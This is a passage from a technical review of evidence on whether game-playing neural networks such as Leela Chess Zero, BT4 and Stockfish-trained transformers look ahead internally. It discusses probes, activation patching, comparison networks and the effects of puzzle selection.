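
The 50 saved checkpoints would allow a stronger test. If thinking helps by improving the decoded plan, the number of extra levels solved with thinking should rise most when probe scores rise most. Bush and colleagues do not report this comparison. Noise could make it difficult because the checkpoints are only a million steps apart. If thinking lets an agent solve an extra 5% of 1,000 levels, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, which may exceed the real change between neighbouring checkpoints. Using the 50,000 medium levels in Boxoban's validation set would reduce the standard error to about 0.1 points, and comparing checkpoints five or ten million steps apart would also help.

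Comparing checkpoints with the same success rate would remove general skill as an explanation. This is hard within one training run because skill and probe scores rise together, but researchers could take checkpoints from several runs that solve the same share of medium levels without thinking, then test whether those with higher probe scores benefit more from thinking. These checkpoints would also have the same number of failures to correct, so their gains would be easier to compare. Neither Sokoban team reports such a test.

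These results have been only partly repeated across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five copies of each architecture and tracked their success rates. In 2025, they also examined the finished weights of five DRC(3,3) networks and found the competition between directions in most of them, but they report when it emerged for only one. The co-emergence result of Bush and colleagues also comes from a single run. If the competition emerged at different times in different runs, and the benefit of thinking shifted with it, it would be much harder to attribute both to general progress in training.

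The most informative experiment would be to steer early checkpoints, but neither team reports doing this. An early agent may fail the steering levels even without steering, so researchers should record which route it starts to follow as well as whether it solves the level. They would also need to test steering in random directions as a control at every checkpoint, because a weak agent may be easier to disrupt.

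Suppose that probes could decode a route after 10 million training steps, but adding the probe's directions did not change the agent's route until 30 million. The agent would probably not have been using the decoded route before then. If extra thinking time also began to help at 30 million steps, that coincidence would be much better evidence than a correlation with probe scores. Alternatively, steering might start to work long before extra thinking time began to help. The agent would then be following a plan before it could use extra time to improve one, and a checkpoint from that period would be a particularly useful comparison network. Comparing it with the finished agent would show what the ability to improve a plan adds, because both would have the same capacity and a plan that guided their actions.

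## Smaller and untrained networks as baselines for look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero comes in many sizes, so Jenner and colleagues could compare the large network they studied with a much smaller one. They used the small network only to choose test positions and did not examine its internals. They also made an untrained copy of the large network, with random weights, as a baseline for a probe.

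### The network and the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches guided by an earlier network, so training rewarded it for predicting what a search would find. The network plays well without external search. A bot using a slightly smaller policy network reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

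The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares (64 × 64, or 4,096, in total) that sets how much one takes in from the other. The network scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about future moves in the activations of those moves' squares.

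The dataset began as about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

The small network, Little Demon 2, is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the large network. The team discarded every puzzle in which Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. They kept the remaining puzzles only if the large network gave each of those moves at least 50% and Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. The requirement on the reply was meant to keep the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The first filter resembles the selection of hard Sokoban levels by a weaker agent, but here the suspected planner also had to succeed.

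### Activation patching

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. To find where the network stores the information behind the knight move, the team made a copy of the position with a change at h6. This square is on the same file as h4, so the change could affect the rook's attack.

The researchers used activation patching. They ran the network on the original position and an altered version, then ran it on the original again with the activations of one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If this makes the knight move much less likely, the original activations must have contained information that the choice depended on.

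In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the inputs differ only there. In a late layer, patching g6 had the largest effect, because the network computes the score of the knight move partly from that square. In between, the largest effect came from patching h4, which the rook reaches only two moves later.

Jenner and colleagues measured these effects in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

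Across the puzzles, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The baseline was the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of 61 other squares, excluding the first move's target and the altered square. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding baseline because it uses whichever of those squares matters most in each puzzle.

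The team also used the small network to help choose the altered positions. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced the large network's probability for the correct move to below 10% while reducing Little Demon 2's log odds by no more than 0.2, and used the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. They did this to avoid obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the first move lands.

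This procedure guarantees a large effect somewhere in the large network, whose probability for the correct move falls from at least 50% to below 10%, a drop of more than 2.2 in log odds. It also guarantees a small effect on Little Demon 2. The difference between the two networks' responses therefore follows from the procedure and isn't a finding. But the selection doesn't determine which square inside the large network carries the effect, so the result for the third move's target is informative.

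### From the future move to the present one

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) seems to carry it. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's largest attention weight was the one linking these two squares in that direction.

Setting this one attention weight in L12H12 to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. But the effect of the single weight was this large only in a minority of puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

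The team also tested whether the network computes what a piece could do after the third move. They found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

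These controls all compare one part of the large network with another, so differences in capacity or playing strength can't explain the results. They are good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles. A non-planning explanation would need the network to recognise, for example, that a rook on h4 would attack the king, and to count this in favour of the knight move. That comes close to look-ahead, although the network need not work through the line move by move.

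### What the untrained copy controls for

The probe predicts the target square of the third move when given the target square of the first. Its form imitates an attention head. Let h_y be the activations at square y, h_1 the activations at the first move's target, and U and V two matrices that the probe learns. Then

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

and the probe turns the 64 scores into probabilities. Each matrix is 32 × 768, so the two have 49,152 parameters in total. The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

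The probe's accuracy on the large trained network peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on the untrained copy. The correct answers were the same for both networks, as in the untrained-ResNet test proposed for Sokoban, so the 77-point gap must come from what the large network learned in training, not from the probe or the architecture.

But a trained network could beat the untrained copy without looking ahead. It might represent which pieces are undefended, which squares a rook can reach and how exposed the king is, and these facts could make the third move much easier to predict. The untrained copy represents none of them in a useful form, so comparing the two networks doesn't show how much of the gap these facts explain. The untrained copy is also a weak baseline because the probe compares only two squares at a time, and in an untrained network those squares probably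 contain little usable information about the rest of the board. The single-square probes on the raw Sokoban board had the same weakness.

A better baseline would be a trained network that plays chess reasonably well without looking ahead. Little Demon 2 may be such a network, but nobody has shown that it is, and Jenner and colleagues did not probe it.

The choice of puzzles also makes a high score easier to reach. The large network solves all of them, and the opponent's reply is nearly forced, so usually only one third move is sensible. In ordinary positions, the third move often depends on what the opponent does, so no probe could be right 92% of the time.

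### What selection by the small network does to the data

As with the hard Sokoban levels, a weaker player's failure doesn't show why a puzzle is difficult. Filtering with Little Demon 2 removes the puzzles that its rules of thumb solve, but the large network could have learned many more such rules. It may recognise a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook check because similar attacks appeared in its training.

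The filter also builds a performance gap into the data, because in every puzzle the large network gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and the small network gives it at most 10%. If the small network had failed the look-ahead tests on these puzzles, the result would have been hard to interpret, since a probe or patch can hardly find the correct line in a network that never computed it. Little Demon 2 may also miss some long-range attacks simply because it uses convolution, which can't link distant squares in one step as the large network's attention can.

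The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. In the original collection, the share was 47%. Given the total numbers of puzzles, this means that about 4.4% of the puzzles with matching squares passed the filter, compared with 0.8% of the others. A small network that had learned not to give pieces away would fail many sacrifice puzzles, and many of the selected puzzles may have passed the filter for this reason.

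Jenner and colleagues reported the imbalance and repeated their tests on both groups. The effects were generally much stronger when the first two target squares matched. When they differed, most results showed the same pattern more weakly. The head L12H12 was an exception, because removing the weight between the third and first targets had less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. The team suggests that L12H12 may have a different function in these puzzles. They also tested whether the head was carrying information to the second move's target instead, and found an even smaller effect.

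The averages for the full set therefore mostly reflect sacrifices. Without the filter, matching and non-matching puzzles would have had about equal weight, and the average effects would probably have been smaller. There would still be evidence that the third move's target matters, but the claim that one head carries the information to the first move would apply to fewer puzzles.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

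Cruz (2025) examined this dependence on puzzle type in more detail in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering the target squares of its moves in order of first use. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares, and in a 122 puzzle, the third move lands where the opponent has just moved.

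The third move's target square mattered most in puzzles of type 112, less in type 123 and least in type 122. L12H12 was the most important head in type 112, while the other two types did not depend strongly on any single head. Within type 112, L12H12 was more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate than in those that did not. The look-ahead mechanism is therefore less general than it appeared, and is partly specialised for sacrifices that lead to mate.

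The same pattern appeared later in the line. The fifth move's target had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move captured on the third move's target and the fifth move landed elsewhere. It had almost no effect when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. In some types of puzzle, L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's target. The network seems to reuse one mechanism at several points in a line, which is evidence against a separate memorised rule for each depth.

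The look-ahead has a limited range. In 7-move puzzles, patching the seventh move's target square had only a small effect, and probes predicted that square only slightly better than probes on a random network did. This baseline is useful because it shows how little the seventh-move probe found. In one set of 5-move puzzles, the random network's scores were notably higher for the first and second moves than for later ones, so a single baseline figure can't be used for every move in a line.

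Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. This required positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with confidence how each line would continue. The solver's moves had to land on four different squares, and the choice could not be easy for Little Demon 2 or made easy by a quick checkmate. Of about four million puzzles, only 609 qualified.

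In these positions, patching the third move's target in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so it seems to look ahead along both. But the legal moves' probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that makes one move less attractive makes the others more likely. The network could therefore produce this result without comparing the lines before its final output. L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line separately. This would be search if it is enough to evaluate two lines in parallel and choose the one with the higher score. A stricter definition would require the network to use the result of one line while evaluating the other, and the experiment gives no evidence of that.

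Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The comparison networks don't help separate the two, since the random one has learned no patterns and Little Demon 2 was again used only to select puzzles.

### Look-ahead in puzzles the network gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the large network solved, because if it had failed, they would not have known which line to look for. But this makes it impossible to separate look-ahead from success in their data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* separates them by examining "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct first move is the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output.

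To find such puzzles, the study reads out a move after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. This is a version of a method called the logit lens. The researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using Little Demon 2 as the filter once more. They also required the network to find the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. For comparison, they assembled 23,601 solved puzzles. (They and Cruz give the small network's thresholds as 5% and 70%, whereas the original paper's appendix gives 10% and 50%.)

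| Measure | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of the third-move probe | 90% | 79% |
| Network's average estimate of its chance of winning | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| The same estimate after the correct first move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

The look-ahead tests gave similar results in both groups, with somewhat smaller effects in the forgotten puzzles. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

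They then took 2,068 of these puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, and removed the weight in L12H12 that links the third and first targets. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights and 5.8% when they removed only the largest of those. The middle-layer solution therefore depended on look-ahead in a substantial share of puzzles, even though the network ultimately played a different move.

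The final choice was usually safer. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. When the researchers steered the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search used in training would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training method did not cause these errors.

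This is good evidence that look-ahead can occur without success. It doesn't separate look-ahead from every kind of competence, because the network still had to find the correct move at some layer. A puzzle that the network doesn't solve at any layer would be a harder test.

The finding also weakens the case for treating the small network, Little Demon 2, as a non-planner. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, including networks a third as wide. They did not examine Little Demon 2, but it too might find a sacrifice partway through its computation and then reject it. Its failure on a puzzle shows only that it gave the right move little probability.

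Reading out moves before the final layer also provides a set of weaker players that share the large network's weights. In a tournament between them, the players read out after layers 11, 12 and 13 had ratings of 1117, 1356 and 1670, and the full network had 2268. Strength rises steeply in the same layers where the third move's information reaches the first move's square, which would make sense if look-ahead improved play. But these layers do many other things, and the network never learned to produce good moves from its middle layers, so the early players may be weak for other reasons.

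### Tracing rival moves in BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela transformer. They took the positions for their main measurements from real games, without using Little Demon 2 to select them. They trained replacement layers that approximate BT4's computation with a small number of active features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". By switching features off, they identified the 100 that most influenced each of the network's top two moves.

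They measured overlap as the number of features common to both sets divided by the number in either:

| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Network confident in its first choice | 1.63% |
| Network torn between two moves | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. That fits Cruz's finding that information seems to travel separately within each line. But the network scores each move from the two squares involved, so different moves would probably depend on different features even without look-ahead. The overlap figures don't measure whether a feature represents a future move. In one example, the study's method also recovers the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found, but one example can't show how common look-ahead is in ordinary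 positions.

Another example shows that a network's failure can be a poor guide to what it represents. In this position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Such errors are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles without external search. The team traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence, although intervening on some of those features changed the probabilities by only a few percentage points.

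### The missing tests

None of these four studies reports running the look-ahead tests on Little Demon 2 or on a set of puzzles that Little Demon 2 can solve. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also used 10,000 puzzles that were not filtered using a small network, but only to read out moves at each layer and to test steering. It found forgotten puzzles in smaller Leela networks but did not repeat the patching, ablation or probing on those networks.

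The existing data is poorly suited to running the patching test on the small network. Researchers chose the altered positions to have almost no effect on that network's output, so patching would probably show little regardless of what the network computes. They would need puzzles that both networks solve, with alterations that spoil the third move but leave the first looking just as good.

Such puzzles would also test the small network's behaviour. If it kept choosing the same first move after the puzzle was altered to make the follow-up impossible, it would probably not be relying on the follow-up, which would be some evidence that it does not plan, at least in those positions. If its choice changed, researchers could patch the third move's target square to see whether information about the follow-up passes through it, as it does in the large network.

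The probe is easier to transfer because a convolutional network normally also keeps separate activations for each square. Researchers could train it to predict the third move from Little Demon 2's activations on the original 22,500 puzzles, with the same correct answers. If its accuracy reached 80%, most of the large network's advantage over the untrained copy would reflect knowledge that a much weaker player also has. If its accuracy were only 20%, ordinary chess knowledge would be a less plausible explanation, although the networks would still differ in capacity.

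Testing the large network on easy puzzles would show whether its look-ahead depends on difficulty. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position, and they expect simple rules to be enough in many. If patching the third move's target square had the same effect in puzzles that Little Demon 2 can solve, filtering with the small network would not have selected for look-ahead. If the effect almost disappeared, the filter would have worked roughly as intended, and researchers could compare the same network when it looks ahead and when it doesn't. They would have to compare sacrifices with sacrifices, because a difference in puzzle type could also explain the result.

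## Chess transformers trained on engine outputs

Another candidate for a chess network that does not plan is a transformer trained to predict a chess engine's judgments and then run without the engine. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained the best-known example and described it in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, which they later retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Amortizing planning means doing it once, during training, and reusing the result at every move. The two titles describe how the network plays and what it learned to approximate, but not whether it looks ahead internally.

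### From Stockfish's evaluations to a move

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess, mostly between humans of widely varying strength, and collected every distinct position. They ran Stockfish 16, a very strong engine with hand-written search, for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This gave them about 15.3 billion move evaluations across roughly 530 million positions.

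Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted them into win percentages:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and one of three pawns becomes 75%. The team divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict which bin a move falls into. The network receives a text description of the current position, with a separate token, or unit of input, for each of the 64 squares. The description includes almost none of the game's history.

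The team also trained networks on two other targets, and each target requires a different way of choosing a move:

| Training target | What the network predicts | How the program chooses a move |
|---|---|---|
| Action-value | Stockfish's win percentage for a given move | Runs the network once per legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value |
| State-value | Stockfish's win percentage for a position | Makes each legal move, runs the network on the new position, and plays the move that is worst for the opponent |
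| Behavioural cloning | Stockfish's preferred move | Runs the network once and plays the most probable move |

The main results come from action-value networks of three sizes. The two smaller ones have eight layers and the largest has 16. Ruoss and colleagues compared them in a tournament with Stockfish and with AlphaZero, with and without its search program:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
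|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2007 | 85.5% |
| 136 million parameters | 2224 | 92.1% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1853 | 82.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2706 | 99.1% |

On Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. A player rated 200 points above another can expect to score about 75% in games between them.

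The puzzles range in difficulty from 399 to 2867 on the Lichess scale, and a player must find every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the scores. Ruoss and colleagues plot accuracy by difficulty without giving the figures. Stockfish did best at every level, followed by Leela, AlphaZero with search, and the largest of the new networks, which nearly matched AlphaZero.

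### The effects of depth and training target

To test the effect of depth, the team trained small networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters, so the deeper ones were also narrower.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that depth helps up to about 16 layers. They suggest that a transformer may learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so a deeper network could search further. The results support this only weakly. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, and with 1,000 test puzzles, the small differences between eight, 16 and 32 layers could be noise. The large improvement at eight layers may mean that look-ahead needs that many layers, or just that working out which pieces attack which takes several.

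The choice of target also made a large difference. When the team trained small networks on the same one million games, the action-value network solved 83.3% of puzzles, the state-value network 77.5% and the behavioural-cloning network 65.7%. But the action-value network had more training examples, because each position supplies many action-values and only one state-value or best move. When all three networks had 40 million training examples, the action-value and state-value networks played about equally well, rating 252 and 264 points above the behavioural-cloning network. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that behavioural cloning does worse mainly because a single best move carries less information than a set of values. The behavioural-cloning network also chooses its move in one pass, whereas the programs for the other two compare every legal move.

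Giving Stockfish more time to produce the labels did not clearly help. A network with nine million parameters solved 84.0% of puzzles when trained on 50-millisecond evaluations and 83.3% when trained on half-second evaluations. If the network were reproducing Stockfish's search in any detail, one might expect better labels to produce a better player, but a network this small may be unable to learn the difference.

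### Three meanings of "without search"

"Without search" can mean that no search program runs when the network plays, that the network does not look ahead internally, or that it cannot search. Only the first can follow from how the researchers built the player, and even that needs some qualification.

Behavioural cloning most clearly fits the presumption of no planning, since the program runs the network once and plays the result. The state-value program makes every legal move on the board and compares the resulting positions, which is a search one move deep. The action-value program compares the predicted outcomes of every legal move without computing the new positions. In both cases, the program and network together plan one move ahead in a minimal sense, even if the network only recognises patterns.

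In a further exception, some of the moves behind the Lichess ratings came from the search engine Stockfish, though only in positions that were already won. The networks tended to switch between ways of winning these positions without finishing the game, so when a network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish preferred.

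Ruoss and colleagues write that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead" and that it solves puzzles by greedily using good value estimates. This describes how the program uses the network's estimates to choose a move. The network could still produce good estimates by looking ahead internally, and whether it does is an empirical question that the program's decision rule can't settle.

The claim that the network can't search is the strongest and the least plausible. A 16-layer network performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, so it can't carry out a search of unlimited length. It could still carry out a short search, and could follow several lines in parallel on different squares. The suggestion that deeper networks might search further assumes that such a search is possible.

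### Reasons to presume that they do not plan

There are several reasons to expect that these networks don't plan. They spend the same amount of computation on a difficult position as on an obvious one. They can't carry a plan from one move to the next, and they are trained on shuffled positions instead of whole games. Training also rewards only how close a prediction is to Stockfish's, not deliberation.

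The argument from rewards is weaker than it looks. In Sokoban, an agent is penalised for each step it spends computing instead of moving. A transformer runs all its layers whatever they compute, so look-ahead takes no extra time, and training can favour it whenever it improves predictions. The labels also come from Stockfish's search. In a position where a sacrifice wins in three moves, Stockfish's evaluation depends on those moves, and looking ahead may be the most reliable way to predict it.

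The networks' mistakes are somewhat better evidence. Chess players of National Master level and above reviewed games by the largest network and found that in most of its losses to other programs, it lost because of a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop. The opponent replied by advancing a neighbouring pawn, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened the queen's path to it. A player that reliably considered the opponent's reply and the capture that followed would have avoided this. In another game, the network strongly favoured a rook capture and rated its own position as better, but its evaluation reversed on the next move. Both errors are consistent with a player that judges positions without looking ahead, but also with one that looks ahead only sometimes or stops one move too soon.

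Other mistakes are not evidence for or against look-ahead. In one position, the smallest network could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it began the longer route. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the faster mate scored no higher in training. A perfect planner with the same goal might also have chosen the longer route.

### Leela belongs to much the same class

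The main evidence against the presumption comes from the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. Self-play produced the games for its training, but the network learned from them by supervised training on search results, as the Stockfish-trained networks did. Ruoss and colleagues nevertheless contrast their supervised networks with Leela's, which they describe as trained by self-play and reinforcement learning.

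| | Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | Leela network of Jenner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 270 million | 109 million |
| Layers | 16 | 15 |
| Training target | Stockfish's evaluation of each move | How often a search explored each move |
| Training positions | Mostly human games | Self-play games |
| Network passes per move | One per legal move | One |

Ruoss and colleagues ran a Leela network of the same generation, apparently the same one, without its search program in their tournament. Its rating was 2292, compared with 2299 for their own largest network. Its strength also supports their suspicion about behavioural cloning, because it chooses a move in one pass but learned from a full distribution over moves.

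Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks are similar in architecture and strength, so the Stockfish-trained one may also have learned internal look-ahead or search. This is a reasonable inference, since one pass and supervised training did not prevent Leela from having look-ahead.

But the inference is not conclusive, because the differences could matter. Leela has to choose among all legal moves in one pass, so it may need to find promising continuations for several of them. The action-value network has an easier task because it evaluates one move at a time, though the value of a sacrifice still depends on the moves that follow. Leela's training targets also indicate directly which moves a search favored exploring, while Stockfish's win percentages indicate only how good each move was.

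### What the Chessformer results add

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) introduced the Chessformer, another transformer that plays without a search program. They trained it on self-play games in which a Leela-style program searched 600 positions per move. The largest version has 243 million parameters and 15 layers. Monroe and Chalmers built two players from it. One plays the move the network ranks highest in a single pass. The other evaluates the position after each legal move and chooses the best, which they describe as emulating a search of depth 1.

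| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, single pass | 2347 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
| Chessformer, one-move search | 2385 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | 93.5% | 427 billion |

The single-pass player solves as many puzzles as the largest Stockfish-trained network, using about a thirtieth of the computation. Monroe and Chalmers attribute much of this efficiency to how their network represents the positions of squares relative to each other. A distant square on a bishop's diagonal can matter more to the bishop than the square next to it. The result shows that play at this level requires neither a very large network nor a separate evaluation of each legal move. Better board representation could improve both look-ahead and pattern recognition, so the result does not show how the network chooses its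 moves.

The one-move external search reduces the share of unsolved puzzles from 6.5% to 2.4%, although it raises the rating by only 38 points. The single pass evidently misses some solutions that this search finds. But the two players use different outputs of the network, trained on different targets, so the gap doesn't show that the single pass looks ahead by less than one move.

Monroe and Chalmers also show three positions that they consider evidence of humanlike understanding. In one, the network finds the only drawing move and rates a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own side as winning easily. The position is a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through. Proving by look-ahead that no attack will ever succeed would be impractical, so the network probably recognised the arrangement.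 This shows that a network can evaluate some positions well without look-ahead, but not that it evaluates every position this way.

Another position involves a pawn advance that traps a rook. The network gives the advance a probability of 37%, but only 4.76% when another pawn that makes the trap possible is removed. Its choice therefore depends on whether the trap works, which it could determine by looking ahead to the rook's possible escapes or by recognising the pattern of a trapped rook. The remaining example is a famous game in which the winner marched the king up a crowded board. The network picks the right move at each of White's turns, which Monroe and Chalmers describe as long-term planning. However, it receives a new position each time, with the king already further along, so it might rate each step highly without looking ahead to the whole march.

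Most of the Chessformer's attention heads each follow the moves of a single type of piece. Look-ahead would need such heads, but so would recognizing a current threat, such as a rook attacking a queen. Jenner and colleagues could connect similar heads in Leela to look-ahead only by disabling them at the squares of future moves, and Monroe and Chalmers report no such test for the Chessformer.

### A Stockfish-trained transformer on unusual positions

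A network that relies on familiar patterns might fail where the patterns are unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They removed from its training data all positions that only pawn promotion can produce, such as those with three white queens. Then they tested it on these positions, shuffled starting positions, and artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

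| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The program did not prevent the network from choosing illegal moves, so the high share of legal moves shows that the network learned much more than a list of positions. The only illegal moves in the unusual puzzles were moves of a pinned piece, which expose the player's own king. This happened in four of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece. Avoiding such moves could involve checking the opponent's reply, but a network could also learn to recognise a piece standing between its king and an enemy queen.

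The quality of the moves is harder to judge, because agreement with Stockfish falls when several moves are equally good, as at the start of a game. On the puzzles, which have only one good move at each turn, the network did almost as well with unusual combinations of pieces as with ordinary ones. It generalised successfully, but the unusual positions may still contain familiar tactics, since an extra queen in one corner need not affect a tactic in another.

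Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Among the six players, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last and won about 15% of its games. Ruoss and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their smallest network, which rated 2054 on Lichess in standard chess but 1539 in Chess960.

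On Lichess, however, the network of Mészáros and colleagues was rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. They suggest that Stockfish searches the same way in both variants, while humans lose the advantage of memorised openings in Chess960. The network also faced humans in 57% of its Chess960 games but only 14% of its standard ones. The size of the drop in Chess960 therefore depends on the network's opponents as well as on how it chooses its moves.

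These results may not hold for the strongest Stockfish-trained networks, because Mészáros and colleagues' network is much weaker than Ruoss and colleagues' largest one. It solves 58.8% of ordinary puzzles from start to finish, while the stronger network scored 93.5% on a different set of puzzles.

### Why a failure does not identify the method

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that their network struggles when a game requires long-term planning or new strategies. That describes its performance fairly, but it doesn't show whether the network looks ahead. A network that looks ahead could still struggle if its evaluations of the positions it foresees are poor, which may happen when those positions are unlike its training data.

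In a hypothetical position, White has three knights. Move A gives up White's queen, but two moves later a knight attacks Black's king and queen at once and wins the queen. With correct play, White then has a 90% chance of winning. Move B is quiet and gives White a 60% chance.

A heuristic player has learned that losing the queen is usually bad, so it gives move A a 10% chance of winning. A look-ahead player foresees the knight's attack, but it has never seen an ending with three knights and wrongly gives move A a 45% chance. Both correctly give move B a 60% chance, so both choose B and miss A, the better move.

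Suppose a researcher moves a black pawn so that it guards the square the knight needs. Move A then loses the queen for nothing, and White's chance of winning after it is about 5%.

| Player | Score for move A, attack possible | Score for move A, attack prevented | Move chosen in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 10% | 10% | B |
| Look-ahead with poor evaluation | 45% | 5% | B |

The two players choose the same move in both positions, so counting correct moves doesn't distinguish them. Only the look-ahead player's score for move A changes when the later attack becomes impossible. Even this change would not be conclusive, because a more sophisticated heuristic player might have learned to recognise squares from which a knight can attack two pieces. Researchers would need to try many positions with different kinds of follow-up, and then run tests inside the network.

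*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that in some puzzles Leela looks ahead along the correct line but still plays a safer move, which is a real example of the same problem.

### No look-ahead tests so far

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested a Stockfish-trained chess transformer for internal look-ahead, whether by probing for future moves or by patching its activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues came closest in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They probed the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and well-placed knights. Their best probes recognised many of these concepts with 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15.

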